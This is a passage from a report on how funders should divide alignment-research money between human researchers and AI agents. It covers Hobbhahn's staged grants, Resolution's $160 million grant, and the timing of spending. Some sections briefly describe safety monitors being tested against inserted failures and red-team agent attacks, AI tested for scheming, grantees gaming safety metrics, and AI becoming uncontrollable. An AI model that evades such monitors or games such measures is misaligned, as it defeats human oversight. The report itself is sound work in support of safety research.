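If researchers responded to pay in the same way, and funders raised total spending on salaries in a field by 10%, pay would rise by nearly 9% and the number of researchers by little more than 1%. The patent study didn't measure salaries, so this only illustrates how a large budget increase could produce very little extra research.

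A single fund doesn't face this problem with agents. It can buy 10% more agent-hours at the list price, though a worldwide surge in demand for agents could raise the price of the processors they run on.

Goolsbee's results apply only partly to alignment research. A £27 million fund is too small to affect the pay of computer scientists in general, but it might affect the pay of the few people with long experience of alignment, whom AI companies also want to hire. Newcomers seem easier to find, since the Alignment Project received more than 800 applications for 60 grants and had invited people from other fields. According to Forbes ASAP, Goolsbee accepts that higher pay can also draw more people into a subject eventually.

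### How the slowest part limits a project

Even an unlimited supply of agents speeds up only the part of a project that agents can do. Computer engineers have long used a formula for this, known as Amdahl's law:

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s/k)

Here s is the share of the work that becomes faster, and k is how many times faster it becomes. Suppose a project needs 100 hours of work, and agents can do 80 of those hours ten times as fast. Those 80 hours shrink to 8 and the other 20 don't change, so the project takes 28 hours, which is only about 3.6 times as fast as before.

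| Share of work that agents speed up | Speed-up if agents are 10 times as fast | If 100 times as fast | If instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

People's 20 hours were originally a fifth of the 100-hour project, but they are now 71% of the 28 hours it takes. Doubling the agents' speed again would cut the total to 24 hours. Halving the time people need, perhaps with better tools for reading logs, would cut it to 18. Once agents are fast, a funder can gain more by spending on the work people still do than on making agents faster.

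The formula assumes the human part stays the same size. It could grow, because agents produce more results for people to check. If the 20 hours became 40, the project would take 48 hours and the speed-up would be only 2.1. The human part could also shrink if researchers reorganised their work, for instance by choosing problems with a score so that fewer results needed careful reading. The value of s could change too, since each new model may be able to take over tasks the last one couldn't.

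### Substitutes and complements

Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, written σ. For agents and people it is

σ = percentage change in (agent-hours ÷ human hours) ÷ percentage change in (price of human time ÷ price of agent time)

If human time becomes 10% more expensive relative to agent time, and research groups respond by using 20% more agent-hours per human hour, the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 2. If they use only 5% more, σ is 0.5. If σ is zero, the ratio of agent-hours to human hours stays the same however prices change. With only these two inputs, economists usually call them substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

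When agents get cheaper, a funder should move its budget towards agents if σ is above 1 and towards people if σ is below 1. Suppose the best way to split £1 million is equally between agents and people, and then the price of agents falls by 90%. If σ is 2, the best split becomes about £910,000 for agents and £90,000 for people. If σ is 0.5, it becomes about £240,000 for agents and £760,000 for people. The funder still gets almost five times as many agent-hours as before when σ is 0.5, but it has to spend most of the savings on people who can make use of them.

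Nobody has measured σ for agents and people in alignment research. The nearest estimate is for compute and research labour at AI companies. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to find out whether a huge supply of AI researchers could keep making progress without a matching supply of processors. They fitted the data in two ways and got opposite answers.

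The first model counts all of a company's research compute. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay, and companies bought far more of it per researcher. Buyers do this when one input can replace another, and the estimate of σ was about 2.6.

The second model counts how many full-scale experiments a company could run, meaning experiments at the scale of the most advanced models. Those models grew so quickly that each full-scale experiment became more expensive, even though each unit of compute became cheaper. If a company has 1,000 times as much compute but its best model takes 1,000 times as much to train, it can run no more full-scale experiments than before. By this count, companies hardly changed the ratio of experiments to researchers as relative prices moved, and the estimate of σ was close to zero.

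The choice between the models depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. The data can't settle this, with at most 44 yearly observations from four companies over eleven years. In alignment research, the answer probably varies by problem. Anthropic's agents found methods on small AI models in a few days, and the first model seems to fit that kind of search better. Showing that a method works on the most advanced systems may require experiments on those systems, and extra agents can't make up for a shortage of processors in such experiments.

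### The argument for moving money to agents

If agents replace researchers, a funder that keeps paying people for the same work is wasting most of its money. In the August study by Chen and colleagues, runs that began with a human idea did no better than runs without one. In *TasteVal*, an agent beat the best expert at about a thirtieth of the cost. At $22 an hour, including experiment compute, the $80,000 a year for a postdoc would buy about 3,600 agent-hours, which a group could use in a fortnight or spread over a year.

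The evidence on pay strengthens this argument. If more salary funding mainly raises existing researchers' pay, public funders may compete with one another and with AI companies for the same few people. Money for AI agents gets additional work done. It would also free experienced researchers from coding and tuning, which may be the quickest way to get more of their time.

### The argument for keeping the posts

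If agents complement researchers, cheaper agents make each expert more valuable. When an expert's projects go 3.6 times as fast, a funder that cuts that expert's post loses 3.6 projects for every one it would have lost before.

Suppose each project needs 20 hours of an expert's time at $150 an hour and 100 agent-hours at $22 each. Each project then costs $5,200, so a budget of $520,000 pays for 100 projects, and 58% of the money goes to people. If the price of agents halves, the same budget pays for 127 projects. But those projects need 2,540 expert hours instead of 2,000, and people's share of the budget rises to 73%. A funder that cut posts because agents had become cheaper would not have enough expert time for the extra projects.

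Studies that gave agents less structured work support this view. Agents did poorly when nobody had supplied a clear question and a way to score the answer, and someone still has to check what they produce. If losing good scientists does lasting damage and losing facilities doesn't, as the departments Waldinger studied suggest, a mistaken cut to posts will be harder to reverse than one to API credits.

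Both arguments can be right about different kinds of work. Agents already seem to replace time people spend coding and tuning known methods, and to make the time they spend choosing problems and judging results more valuable. A budget with a single line for personnel doesn't separate these two kinds of work. On present evidence, a funder could reasonably spend less on people to code and tune methods, use that money for agents, and spend more on people to choose problems and judge results. It would have to revisit that choice as agents improved, since a model that could judge results reliably would replace people's time there too.

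A funder could also measure σ by giving similar groups the same total budget, randomly assigning half to spend more on agents and half to spend more on people, and having outside experts compare the results.

### Where the next experts would come from

Moving money away from coding and tuning would do harm that wouldn't show up for years, because junior researchers do most of that work and learn from it how to judge other people's research. A doctoral student who has spent a month chasing an improvement that turned out to be a bug will look for that bug in an agent's report. Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers brought that kind of experience to the agents' papers.

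If a field has 100 people who can judge alignment research well, a tenth of them leave each year, and each replacement needs five years in a junior post, the field needs 50 junior posts to stay the same size. If funders then halve the number of juniors they take on each year, they eventually save $2 million a year at $80,000 a post. The number of experts stays at 100 for the first five years, because the existing juniors are still finishing their training. Five years after that, it has fallen to about 80. If funders notice then and restore the posts, the first extra experts arrive another five years later, when about 67 are left.

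Raising salaries wouldn't fill the gap quickly, for the reasons Goolsbee gives. Engineering has had similar cycles, in which a shortage raises pay, more students enter the field, and they graduate years after the shortage began.

Individual research groups have little reason to keep training junior researchers when agents can do the work. A professor who spends a grant on agents gets results sooner than one who trains a student, and the trained student may leave for a company. A public funder can take a longer view. It may have to fund junior posts as training, from a separate budget, because ordinary project grants would be judged on output and agents would produce more. Trainees could repeat some of the agents' experiments by hand, or search for errors deliberately planted in the agents' papers. The funder would have to accept that they would produce less new research than today's juniors.

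Data on the Hughes scientists provide a little evidence about what kind of funding produces good trainees. Azoulay and colleagues counted how many people from each laboratory later won one of the early-career prizes. The 73 Hughes scientists had trained 83 winners, or 1.1 each, while the 393 scientists in the comparison group had trained 90, or 0.2 each. Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that talented students may have chosen the better-funded laboratories, so the funding probably explains only part of the difference.

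Junior posts could turn out to be unnecessary. If AI systems can judge alignment research reliably within five years, a funder that kept all 50 posts will have spent about $6 million more than one that halved its intake, though the trainees' research would have some value. Agents may also speed up training, because a student who can run a year's worth of experiments in a week sees many more of them fail. That helps only if the student, rather than the agent, works out why each one failed.

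## Large grants for automated safety research

Two plans from 2026 for large grants divide the money differently between people and AI agents. In April, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests AI models for scheming, proposed grants of more than $100 million that would pay almost entirely for computing. In July, the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving agreed to grant up to $160 million to Resolution, an alignment non-profit whose founders include people who ran the Alignment Project. Resolution will probably spend a much larger share of its money on staff than Hobbhahn's proposal would.

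### From $5 million to $108 million

In *There should be $100M grants to automate AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2026) argues that very powerful AI may arrive soon and that funders should be ready to spend between $1 billion and $50 billion a year on safety over the next two or three years. He wants them to buy AI labour because better salaries and faster hiring can't absorb that much money in time. He says this is his own opinion, not Apollo's.

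An applicant would first describe a "pipeline", meaning a system of agents and software that turns computing into safety work with little human help. The applicant and funder would agree in advance what evidence would justify a bigger grant. By default, this would be a chart plotting some measure of safety against money spent on the pipeline. If the line rose convincingly, the funder would quickly make a second grant. The test for a third grant might be four more points on the chart with little or no sign of diminishing returns, and that grant could come only a few months after the second.

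| Stage | Total | Computing | Salaries and other costs | Share not spent on computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | $5 million | $3 million | $2 million | 40% |
| Second grant | $14 million | $10 million | $4 million | 29% |
| Third grant | $108 million | $100 million | $8 million | 7% |

Hobbhahn gives these amounts as examples and expects them to vary with the team. From the first stage to the third, the computing budget grows 33-fold, while the rest of the budget grows fourfold.

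At $22 per agent-hour, including experiment compute, and $150 per human hour, the first stage would buy about ten agent-hours for every hour of a person's time, and the third would buy 85. A researcher trying to follow everything the agents did would have almost six minutes for each agent-hour in the first stage and 42 seconds in the third. These figures assume that all the other money pays for researchers, so the real times would be shorter. The plan can therefore work only for research in which people don't need to read most of the output.

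Monitoring, Hobbhahn's favourite candidate, is research of that kind. A monitor watches what an AI agent does and flags dangerous actions. To test one, researchers can take records of real agents at work, insert artificial failures and count how many the monitor catches. Hobbhahn thinks they could do this with millions of records. One team of agents can also invent attacks while another improves the defence. Hobbhahn's own organisation, Apollo, is building a product around this research, as he discloses, and so could benefit from such grants.

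Tests of how a model tends to behave are harder to scale, because someone has to judge whether each test is realistic. Hobbhahn suggests listing realistic situations and feared failures, then making a test for each pair, so a thousand situations and a hundred failures would give 100,000 tests. He calls automated conceptual research the "holy grail" for these grants, but he finds models surprisingly bad at it and expects many such projects to fail early.

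### A chart that rises for the wrong reason

One possible measure Hobbhahn suggests is the number of "egregiously misaligned" features that agents find inside a model, where a feature is a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to a concept. A human expert would have to agree that the features were serious and different from one another. A commenter on the post objected that even a well-behaved model has to recognise terrible behaviour. A model that refuses to help a poisoner, for example, needs some concept of poisoning. Agents could therefore find thousands of such features without showing whether the model was safe.

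Hobbhahn accepts that grantees may end up gaming every measure. He would look for more robust measures and, if none held up, would consider that a good reason to stop the programme. This depends on somebody noticing the gaming, but neither the grantee nor the funder has much reason to look hard for it. The grantee wants the next payment, and a funder with a great deal to spend may want to make it.

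Hidden benchmarks like those in Anthropic's August study would help, as would varied visible ones. Anthropic tested resistance to jailbreaks with three ways of disguising harmful requests, so that a method couldn't score well by learning to spot just one.

Designing such measures takes skilled people. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says this design work is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research, and groups it with conceptual work when considering what agents could take over. The $2 million for people in the first stage may therefore matter more than the $3 million for computing.

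Even an honest chart can lead to a bad purchase. Suppose a pipeline finds 300 serious flaws for $3 million, and that further spending brings diminishing returns:

flaws found = 300 × √(spending ÷ $3 million)

With $100 million, the pipeline would have found about 1,730 flaws. The average cost per flaw would have risen from $10,000 to $58,000, and the last few would have cost about $115,000 each. The line on the chart would still be going up. Before either sees the chart, the funder and the applicant should agree on the most they would pay to find one more flaw.

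The same commenter suggested a stricter standard, arguing that a $100 million grant is a noticeable fraction of all the money available for reducing catastrophic risk from AI, so a successful one should solve a noticeable fraction of the problem. Another commenter replied that funders have enough money to make these grants without taking any from existing organisations. A third pointed out that funders are short of staff, so time spent on automation proposals would leave less time for everything else.

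### The shortage of grant assessors

Coefficient Giving quantified this shortage when it advertised for grantmakers in May 2026. It expected a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. It said that when it hires one fewer person, that money usually goes unspent for another year. It had extended the application deadline because too few people had applied, and had closed an open call for proposals so that staff could spend more time finding founders for new projects.

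Some readers doubted that the problem was a lack of suitable people. One named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million, and pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another funder, hires temporary assessors who investigate for a month or two and then allocate millions of dollars. Coefficient replied that good organisations might still fall below its funding threshold, want other funders, or be waiting for someone to examine their latest plans. It also said that finding a founder takes far more time than answering an application.

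The reply is persuasive about new organisations but less so about renewals. Temporary assessors could probably handle straightforward requests from groups with good records, leaving permanent staff free for unusual requests. Public funders already use outside reviewers in much this way.

Larger grants also let each assessor give out more money. To spend $1 billion a year, a funder would need about 33 assessors if each gave out $30 million, but only ten if each gave out $100 million. The risk is that each misjudgement wastes more money.

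Coefficient Giving's commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and it expects them to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. Staff time is still Coefficient's main constraint.

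Some people who heard Hobbhahn's idea wanted funders to study the possible research areas before offering such grants. He answered that announcing the grants would itself prompt people to work out detailed plans. The best candidates may be entrepreneurs with many other options, and he doubts they would commit without a public promise of money. In September, Coefficient Giving opened a broader call of this kind, *Project Tailwind* (2026), for founders who want to launch ambitious AI safety initiatives.

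### Rival teams inside and outside AI companies

Another reader asked Hobbhahn what an outside group could do that a team at Anthropic or OpenAI couldn't, given the companies' advantages in models and computing. His plan partly accounts for those advantages, because a group with a proven pipeline could join one of the companies or help them adopt it.

A public funder would then have to explain why taxpayers should pay for a tool that companies could afford to build themselves. The case for public funding is strongest for auditing, where independence from the company matters most, and weaker for a training method that mainly improves the company's product.

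A critic also argued that large separate grants would produce isolated teams, each trying to raise its score on its own safety measure, and wanted small organisations, academics and companies to work together openly. Hobbhahn would require every recipient, including for-profit companies, to publish enough for others to repeat the work, but only after the third grant, when a team could have spent $127 million. Before then, two teams might spend a year building much the same pipeline without knowing it. Publishing after each stage would cost little and prevent some of this duplication.

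Conceptual research might need an exception. Hobbhahn isn't sure that better agents for conceptual research would help safety more than they would help companies build more powerful AI. He wants recipients to be careful about what they publish and to stop if the work speeds up AI capabilities more than alignment. A public funder would have to decide in advance who makes that judgement, because a recipient that decided to stop would lose its grant.

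### Lending tools like library books

*From a grants economy to a gifts economy* starts from the same shortage of assessors but proposes lending research tools instead of making large grants. Funders would buy or commission tools that individuals can't afford, and lend them as a library lends books. Members could book time on a specialised AI model, renew the booking or join a queue. They would have to prove their skill before using some tools. Funders would choose which tools to stock and leave the choice of projects to members.

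One good tool could serve thousands of people, including some who would never apply for a grant. The proposal also warns that funders in a hurry may send more money through the same small committees to the same recipients. It keeps ordinary grants for teams with well-defined projects.

A sequel, *What research commons can learn from UBI*, compares the idea with universal basic income, which gives everyone cash regardless of whether they deserve it. It cites a 2018 survey in which principal investigators spent 16% of their time preparing proposals and another 6.3% on administration before the award, or about nine hours of a 40-hour week.

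A commenter objected that if anyone could take free GPU time, almost all of it would go to projects the funder wouldn't approve. The sequel largely accepted this and added two limits, a fixed ration per person and a restriction on the type of use. The ration can keep anyone from getting enough computing to do much damage, but the restriction on use has to keep most of the computing from going to work unrelated to safety. Someone would still have to check what type of project each applicant proposes, though that takes much less time than judging its merit. ACCESS already comes close to this in its smallest tier, where applicants write only an abstract.

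A funder could instead divide the $100 million of computing in Hobbhahn's third stage among 5,000 people, giving each $20,000, enough to pay for a run the size of Anthropic's April experiment. If only one in ten used it for alignment, the field would still get 500 runs, probably on a wider range of ideas than any single team would try. But no recipient could afford a $1 million experiment, and experts would have 500 sets of results to check with no money set aside for checking.

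A public funder could use both approaches in sequence. Newcomers would try an idea with their ration, and anyone with a promising result could apply for the first stage of a larger grant.

### Resolution's $160 million

Coefficient confirmed its grant to Resolution six weeks after their first conversation. The grant is the largest Coefficient has made for AI safety. In 2025, when it was called Open Philanthropy, the funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months on an entire call for technical research, which offered grants for anything from API credits to new organisations (Open Philanthropy, 2025).

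Resolution has $108 million firmly committed and could receive another $52 million, depending on its success in hiring and its need for computing. The announced conditions for the additional money do not include research results. Two-thirds of Resolution's money is guaranteed from the beginning, whereas an applicant under Hobbhahn's proposal would receive $5 million, or 4% of the total, before producing any evidence that more spending works.

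These terms suit theoretical research better than those of a staged grant. A mathematician may work for a year without visible progress and then prove something important, and a funder who judged progress by the number of theorems per dollar would reward easy theorems. But these terms give the funder less protection if the research produces nothing useful.

The money will pay for researchers, GPUs for small and medium-sized experiments, and tokens for running AI models. Resolution has ruled out large training runs. At its launch, Resolution aimed for 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. A later advert on Effective Altruism's job board describes it as growing to more than 60 in six months.

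Those people will be expensive. Resolution's *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program*, a job advert from September, lists five salary levels from $236,000 to $930,000 and says researchers who can run their own projects typically join at $236,000 or $346,000. Anthropic (2026) offers the equivalent of $350,000 to $500,000 a year for a short residency that brings senior people from other fields into AI safety. Resolution says it pays well above academic rates but can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

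If Resolution employed 60 people at an average of $346,000, salaries would cost about $21 million a year, or $62 million over three years. That would be 58% of the firm money, before benefits, offices and security. The total could be lower, since the advert for operations staff offers $198,000 and Resolution can't hire everyone on the first day. Salaries would still take a far larger share than the 7% for all non-computing costs in Hobbhahn's third stage.

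### How Resolution plans to use agents

Resolution expects researchers and agents to build up a large body of work together, much as programmers now write software with AI. It doesn't intend to have agents work through a list of problems alone, at least at first. Much of the early effort will go into practical work such as better instructions for coding agents, routine tests, and tools that let one company's model check another's.

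The founders think theory makes more automation possible because it gives them a second way to reject bad ideas. An agent's proposal has to agree with the mathematics and pass an experimental test. If each check let through a fifth of the bad ideas, and the two failed independently, only one bad idea in 25 would pass both. The founders accept that their proofs will describe simplified systems, and they say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

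Their main argument for a large organisation is that different kinds of theory depend on one another. For example, game theorists might show that AI systems that debate each other would be safe once they had settled into the right strategies. That result is useful only if training leads the systems to those strategies, which is a question for people who study how neural networks learn. If separate organisations exchanged ideas every six months and superintelligence arrived in three years, they would have only six chances to solve such problems together.

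A large organisation can also spread the cost of the security it may need for access to the most advanced models. The founders add that one organisation can raise money more easily than many small ones. This benefits Resolution more clearly than the field, as they partly acknowledge. The grant includes a small budget for them to fund outside researchers and shared infrastructure. Inside Resolution, a few research directors will have considerable freedom over topics, hiring and culture, which should make it less likely that everyone pursues the same idea.

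Another reason the founders stayed independent is that they believe safety research inside AI companies has narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental.

Their independence is limited because Coefficient is currently their only funder. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) describes Coefficient as a favourite of Anthropic executives and expects it to be one of the two main channels for new wealth from AI companies. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith, "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation." Resolution wants a mixture of funders later, but many of the new philanthropists are likely to hold shares in AI companies. A public grant covering even a fifth of Resolution's budget would make it less dependent on these donors.

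### Junior researchers and the first months

Resolution's founders worry about their effect on other groups. The field already has too few experienced researchers to lead new organisations, and Resolution wants to hire the same people. It has no plans to recruit or develop researchers who need substantial mentoring. The founders admit that this may reduce opportunities for younger people, and that a healthy science needs new ideas from them. They have asked for suggestions, including postdoc-style positions for young researchers with their own research agendas.

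One of the co-founders, Alex Holness-Tofts, mentors people at MATS on founding organisations and building the field. That may help a few future leaders but doesn't replace years of supervised research. Anthropic's new residency is also for established people, such as professors and senior engineers, though its fellowship takes newer researchers. If the best-paying employers mostly want people with experience, other institutions will have to provide that experience.

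Coefficient could have attached a condition about training junior researchers to its grant, and a public funder could still do so with its own grants. Five per cent of $108 million would pay for 22 junior posts for three years at $80,000 a year. Other organisations could host the posts, so Resolution wouldn't need to change the kind of team it is building.

Resolution launched as Sequent but changed its name because a friend of Irving's already ran a start-up called Sequent. Irving announced the change in *Geoffrey Irving's Shortform* two weeks after the launch and also opened the first hiring round. By September, Resolution was recruiting for a new philosophy team. The team may study whether alignment researchers should delegate conceptual reasoning to AI models at all, and how to validate the results. The answer could limit how far Resolution automates its own work.

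In August, Irving defended the organisation's approach in a public debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent pessimist about alignment. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky said he suspected that aligning superintelligence was beyond current human institutions, and Irving signalled strong disagreement. The grant is only a few months old, so it is too early to judge it by the research it has funded.

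### What a public funder could copy

The staged grant is the most useful feature for a public funder, and it would work at a tenth of the size. Suppose ten teams received $500,000 each, three of them received another $1.4 million each, and one of those three received a further $10.8 million. The whole programme would cost $20 million, less than the Alignment Project. At full size it would cost $200 million, including the money for the nine teams that never reached the last stage. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody knows how many teams would pass each test.

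Agreeing on the test in advance should also make failure easier to defend. An official who stops a project after spending $500,000 on it can show an auditor the condition it didn't meet. A separate body should run the test, as in IARPA's programme on trojans.

A public funder could move faster without giving one official control of all the money. It could approve the full $20 million at the start and let staff release each later payment once a team had passed its test. Reviewers would still choose the first ten teams in an open competition. The Challenge Fund's timetable of about two months shows that a public body can make this choice reasonably quickly.

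Governments would find it harder to copy the way Coefficient finds new organisations. When Coefficient sees a gap, it may recruit a founder, help design the project and pay for it. If a public body did this, it would probably seem to have chosen the winner before the competition opened. A government that gave $160 million to people who had recently run its own grant programme would also face questions about conflicts of interest, however good the choice was. It could reduce the problem by publishing a description of the gap it wanted to fill and inviting anyone to propose an organisation.

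Pay is probably the biggest obstacle. Berger told Smith that government AI safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff, and several of Resolution's founders came from one. Resolution's lowest listed research salary is nearly three times the $80,000 that would cover a postdoc's salary and benefits. A public funder could raise its own pay somewhat, but it would struggle to justify salaries of $670,000 or $930,000, probably far more than the officials overseeing the grant earn. It might do better to pay for computing, testing and junior posts, and leave the highest salaries to philanthropists.

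Ordinary grant rules would also cause problems for a grant spent mostly on computing. If an American university with a 55% overhead rate received the $108 million and charged overhead on all direct costs, $38 million would go to the university's general expenses. The Alignment Project pays monthly in arrears, so under its rule a team that spent $100 million on computing over six months would have to cover about $17 million each month before being reimbursed.

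The funder could avoid both problems by providing computing instead of money, but a public purchase of that size would normally require a formal competition between suppliers. This could easily take longer than the few months between Hobbhahn's second and third stages, so the funder should hold the competition before the first stage begins and sign contracts that let it order more computing later without promising to buy any.

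## Spending now or waiting for cheaper and more capable AI

Even if a contract lets a funder order more computing later, the funder must still decide how much to buy now. The price of a fixed level of AI ability has been falling about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, according to Roodman and Bye's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026). At that rate, agent work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year. A funder that spends everything at the start misses this saving, but waiting delays the results, and the funder may later find that nobody is ready to use the money.

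### What gets 13 times cheaper

Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, looked for the cheapest model that could reach a given score on each of five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a PhD-level science exam at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 per question, more than 700 times cheaper.

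Prices fell 16- to 19-fold a year for mathematics but only 7- to 10-fold a year for games. The decline was fastest when an ability was new, at 75-fold a year, and slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new ability before competition drives the price down.

Waiting saves a funder money only if an older level of AI ability is good enough for the work. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that achieving a fixed benchmark score became 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, while the cost of running the most advanced models rose roughly exponentially. A group that always switches to the newest model may do better research each year without paying less.

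The price of finished work may hardly be falling. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) adjusts more than 21,000 posted prices for model quality and finds that the price of a token fell by about 52% a year at constant quality. That estimate changed considerably when the analysis left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into models' training data. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models use many more tokens to reach an answer. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that token prices have since fallen sharply, but no single price covers all use of AI.

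A reader of Roodman and Bye's article added that open-ended work also involves retries, checks and human approval, so its price probably falls much more slowly than 13-fold a year. That seems right for most alignment research.

### When waiting finishes a job sooner

Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues (1999), in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when a researcher would finish a long calculation sooner by going to the beach first. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months. If a job would take time T with today's technology, and speed grows at a continuous rate r, a researcher who waits for time t before starting finishes after

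t + T × exp(−rt)

Each extra day of waiting delays the start by a day but shortens the job by r × T × exp(−rt) days. Waiting helps as long as it saves more than a day, which means as long as

T × exp(−rt) > 1/r

The left side is how long the job would take if it started at that moment. For the computers in the 1999 paper, 1/r is 26 months. Someone with a 41-month job would finish about three months earlier by taking a year off and then buying a newer computer.

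If AI becomes 13 times cheaper each year, r is the natural logarithm of 13, or about 2.56 a year, and 1/r is about 4.7 months. A three-month project should start now, but a twelve-month project should wait 4.4 months. It would then take 4.7 months and finish about nine months from today.

The rule assumes that the researcher buys one computer and keeps it until the job is done. A group that rents agents can switch to cheaper ones every month. If it started the twelve-month project today and kept its monthly spending constant, it would finish in about six months, three months ahead of the group that waited. Waiting would still reduce the total cost by about a fifth. So with rented agents, waiting can save money but not time, and the rule matters mainly for purchases that tie a project to today's technology.

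*Simulations* (2012), which states the same rule, warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation that will fail at some point. The trend in AI prices is much younger, so extrapolating it requires at least as much caution.

### Three equal payments

Suppose a funder has enough money to buy three units of agent work today. If prices fall 13-fold a year and it spends a third of the money at the start of each year, it gets 1 + 13 + 169 = 183 units. Saving everything for the start of the third year would buy 507 units, but the funder would have no results for two years.

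The 183 units are the most that yearly payments could realistically buy. The calculation assumes that prices keep falling at the same rate, that today's level of ability will still be what the research needs, and that the money pays only for agents. It also assumes that late results are as valuable as early ones and that there is enough useful work for 169 units in the third year.

| How fast the price falls | Waiting finishes a job sooner only if it would take longer than | Units from one payment a year |
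|---|---|---|
| 13-fold a year, the average found by Roodman and Bye | 4.7 months | 183 |
| 4.7-fold a year, their rate for an ability two years old | 7.8 months | 28 |
| 52% a year, the estimate for tokens by Zhu | 16 months | 7.4 |
| No fall per completed task | Waiting never helps | 3 |

The gain also shrinks quickly when people do part of the work. Suppose half the cost of a unit today is pay for someone to check it, and that pay doesn't change. Even if agents become 13 times cheaper every year, three yearly payments buy only about 4.8 units. A unit bought a year from now then costs 54% of today's price, so the funder should buy now if it thinks a result that arrives a year late is worth less than 54% of one that arrives on time.

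### Cotra's case for a large reserve

A funder might also hold money back because AI labour could become exceptionally useful for safety at a particular moment. Ajeya Cotra made this case in an October 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours. At the time, she was advising Coefficient Giving, where she had led technical AI safety grantmaking. She has since moved to METR, according to a summary by her interviewer, Wiblin.

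Cotra expects a period, perhaps only 12 months long, after AI systems automate AI research and before they become too powerful to control. By default, companies would use nearly all of this new labour to build better AI. She wants society to redirect as much of it as possible to alignment, to defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, and to better collective decisions. She would prefer to spread the transition over ten or twenty years, but thinks the same plan would apply either way.

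When Cotra spoke to Wiblin, more than 80% of Coefficient's grant money went to salaries. She thought that within a few years most of it might have to go to API credits or GPU time. Wiblin asked whether the funder should keep billions of dollars ready for the critical period and then spend them very quickly. She broadly agreed, but she didn't want funders to wait until then to start. She suggested repeatedly testing whether agents could do grantees' work, and moving money towards fields such as mathematics if agents were good at them.

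The plan fails if AI goes from useful to uncontrollable within days or weeks, or if the first systems to automate AI research are good at little else. Cotra thinks it is most likely to fail because companies don't redirect much labour to safety. A company with the equivalent of 100,000 excellent researchers might assign 100 of them to safety. Wiblin notes that no company has made a numerical commitment. Outside funders therefore have a reason to prepare to buy the labour themselves.

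Funders who wait may not be able to buy access to the best AI. The leading company could keep its best model for its own use, or charge a very high price because it could use the same processors to train the next model. Money held in reserve might then buy much less just when the funder wanted to spend it. Cotra suggests hedging by owning GPUs and renting them out until they are needed, or by holding shares that would rise with the price of computing.

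A research council can't easily invest its budget in Nvidia shares, but several governments already own AI supercomputers. These governments could reserve the right to move computing time to safety research in an emergency, but they would also need to arrange in advance to run up-to-date models on those machines.

### What takes years to prepare

Cotra wants people to start now on anything with a long lead time, particularly if AI systems won't be able to speed it up much. Her examples include stockpiling protective equipment and building public acceptance of a treaty between the United States and China. She also wants governments to remove the red tape that slows their own use of AI.

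Some theoretical research may have a long lead time too. Cotra points out that a solution may need several insights in sequence. A hundred agents can look for the first insight at once, but none can build on it until one finds it. This is a reason for funding mathematicians before agents can do most of the work, as Resolution is doing.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that weak institutions are the main obstacle to progress on safety, which challenges the reasoning behind a large reserve. Many plans for automated alignment assume that more capable AI will make alignment research more productive, so that safety keeps pace with the danger. Some researchers and forecasters conclude that most alignment work will take place in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. If the paper is right, a funder that saved its money for that period would find too few organisations able to spend it well.

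Experience with existing programmes supports the paper's point about institutions. The Alignment Project took more than six months to go from launch to announcing its winners, which would use up all of a six-month period and over half of a twelve-month one. Cotra sees the same problem at Coefficient, where a junior employee typically finds a grant and then persuades two or more layers of managers. She doubts this process would suit a $1 billion decision.

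More capable AI might remove some of these obstacles. Cotra describes one future in which Coefficient's AI team has grown from 45 people to the equivalent of 1,000, mostly AI systems, and can assess projects much faster. In another future, AI agents are excellent at mathematics but still make terrible mistakes in grantmaking, so people remain the bottleneck. Public bodies should probably plan for the second case, because their rules require named people to take responsibility for decisions.

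Cotra and the paper disagree about how much a large reserve could achieve, but both give a funder reason to pay for institutions early. Those institutions will be ready to use the reserve if Cotra is right, and according to the paper they are what the field lacks most.

### What a year's delay costs

A late result can lose most of its value. If researchers find a better way to test for deception after a company has released a dangerous model, the test can't inform the decision to release it. A year's delay also gives other researchers one less year to improve the method or show that it doesn't work.

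Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* gives one reason to wait. Companies in many industries need ways to check AI systems' work, so they will spend heavily on developing them, and alignment researchers may be able to use the results. But Carlsmith warns that AI might transform science in general only after much of the time needed for alignment research has passed.

Waiting can also make money for agents go further, but it doesn't do the same for salaries. Suppose a funder spends $400,000 a year on five junior researchers and the same amount on agents. If it postpones the spending on agents for a year and prices fall 13-fold, the $400,000 buys what would cost $5.2 million today. The same sum for salaries, if postponed, still pays five researchers for only one year, and the original five may have taken other jobs by then.

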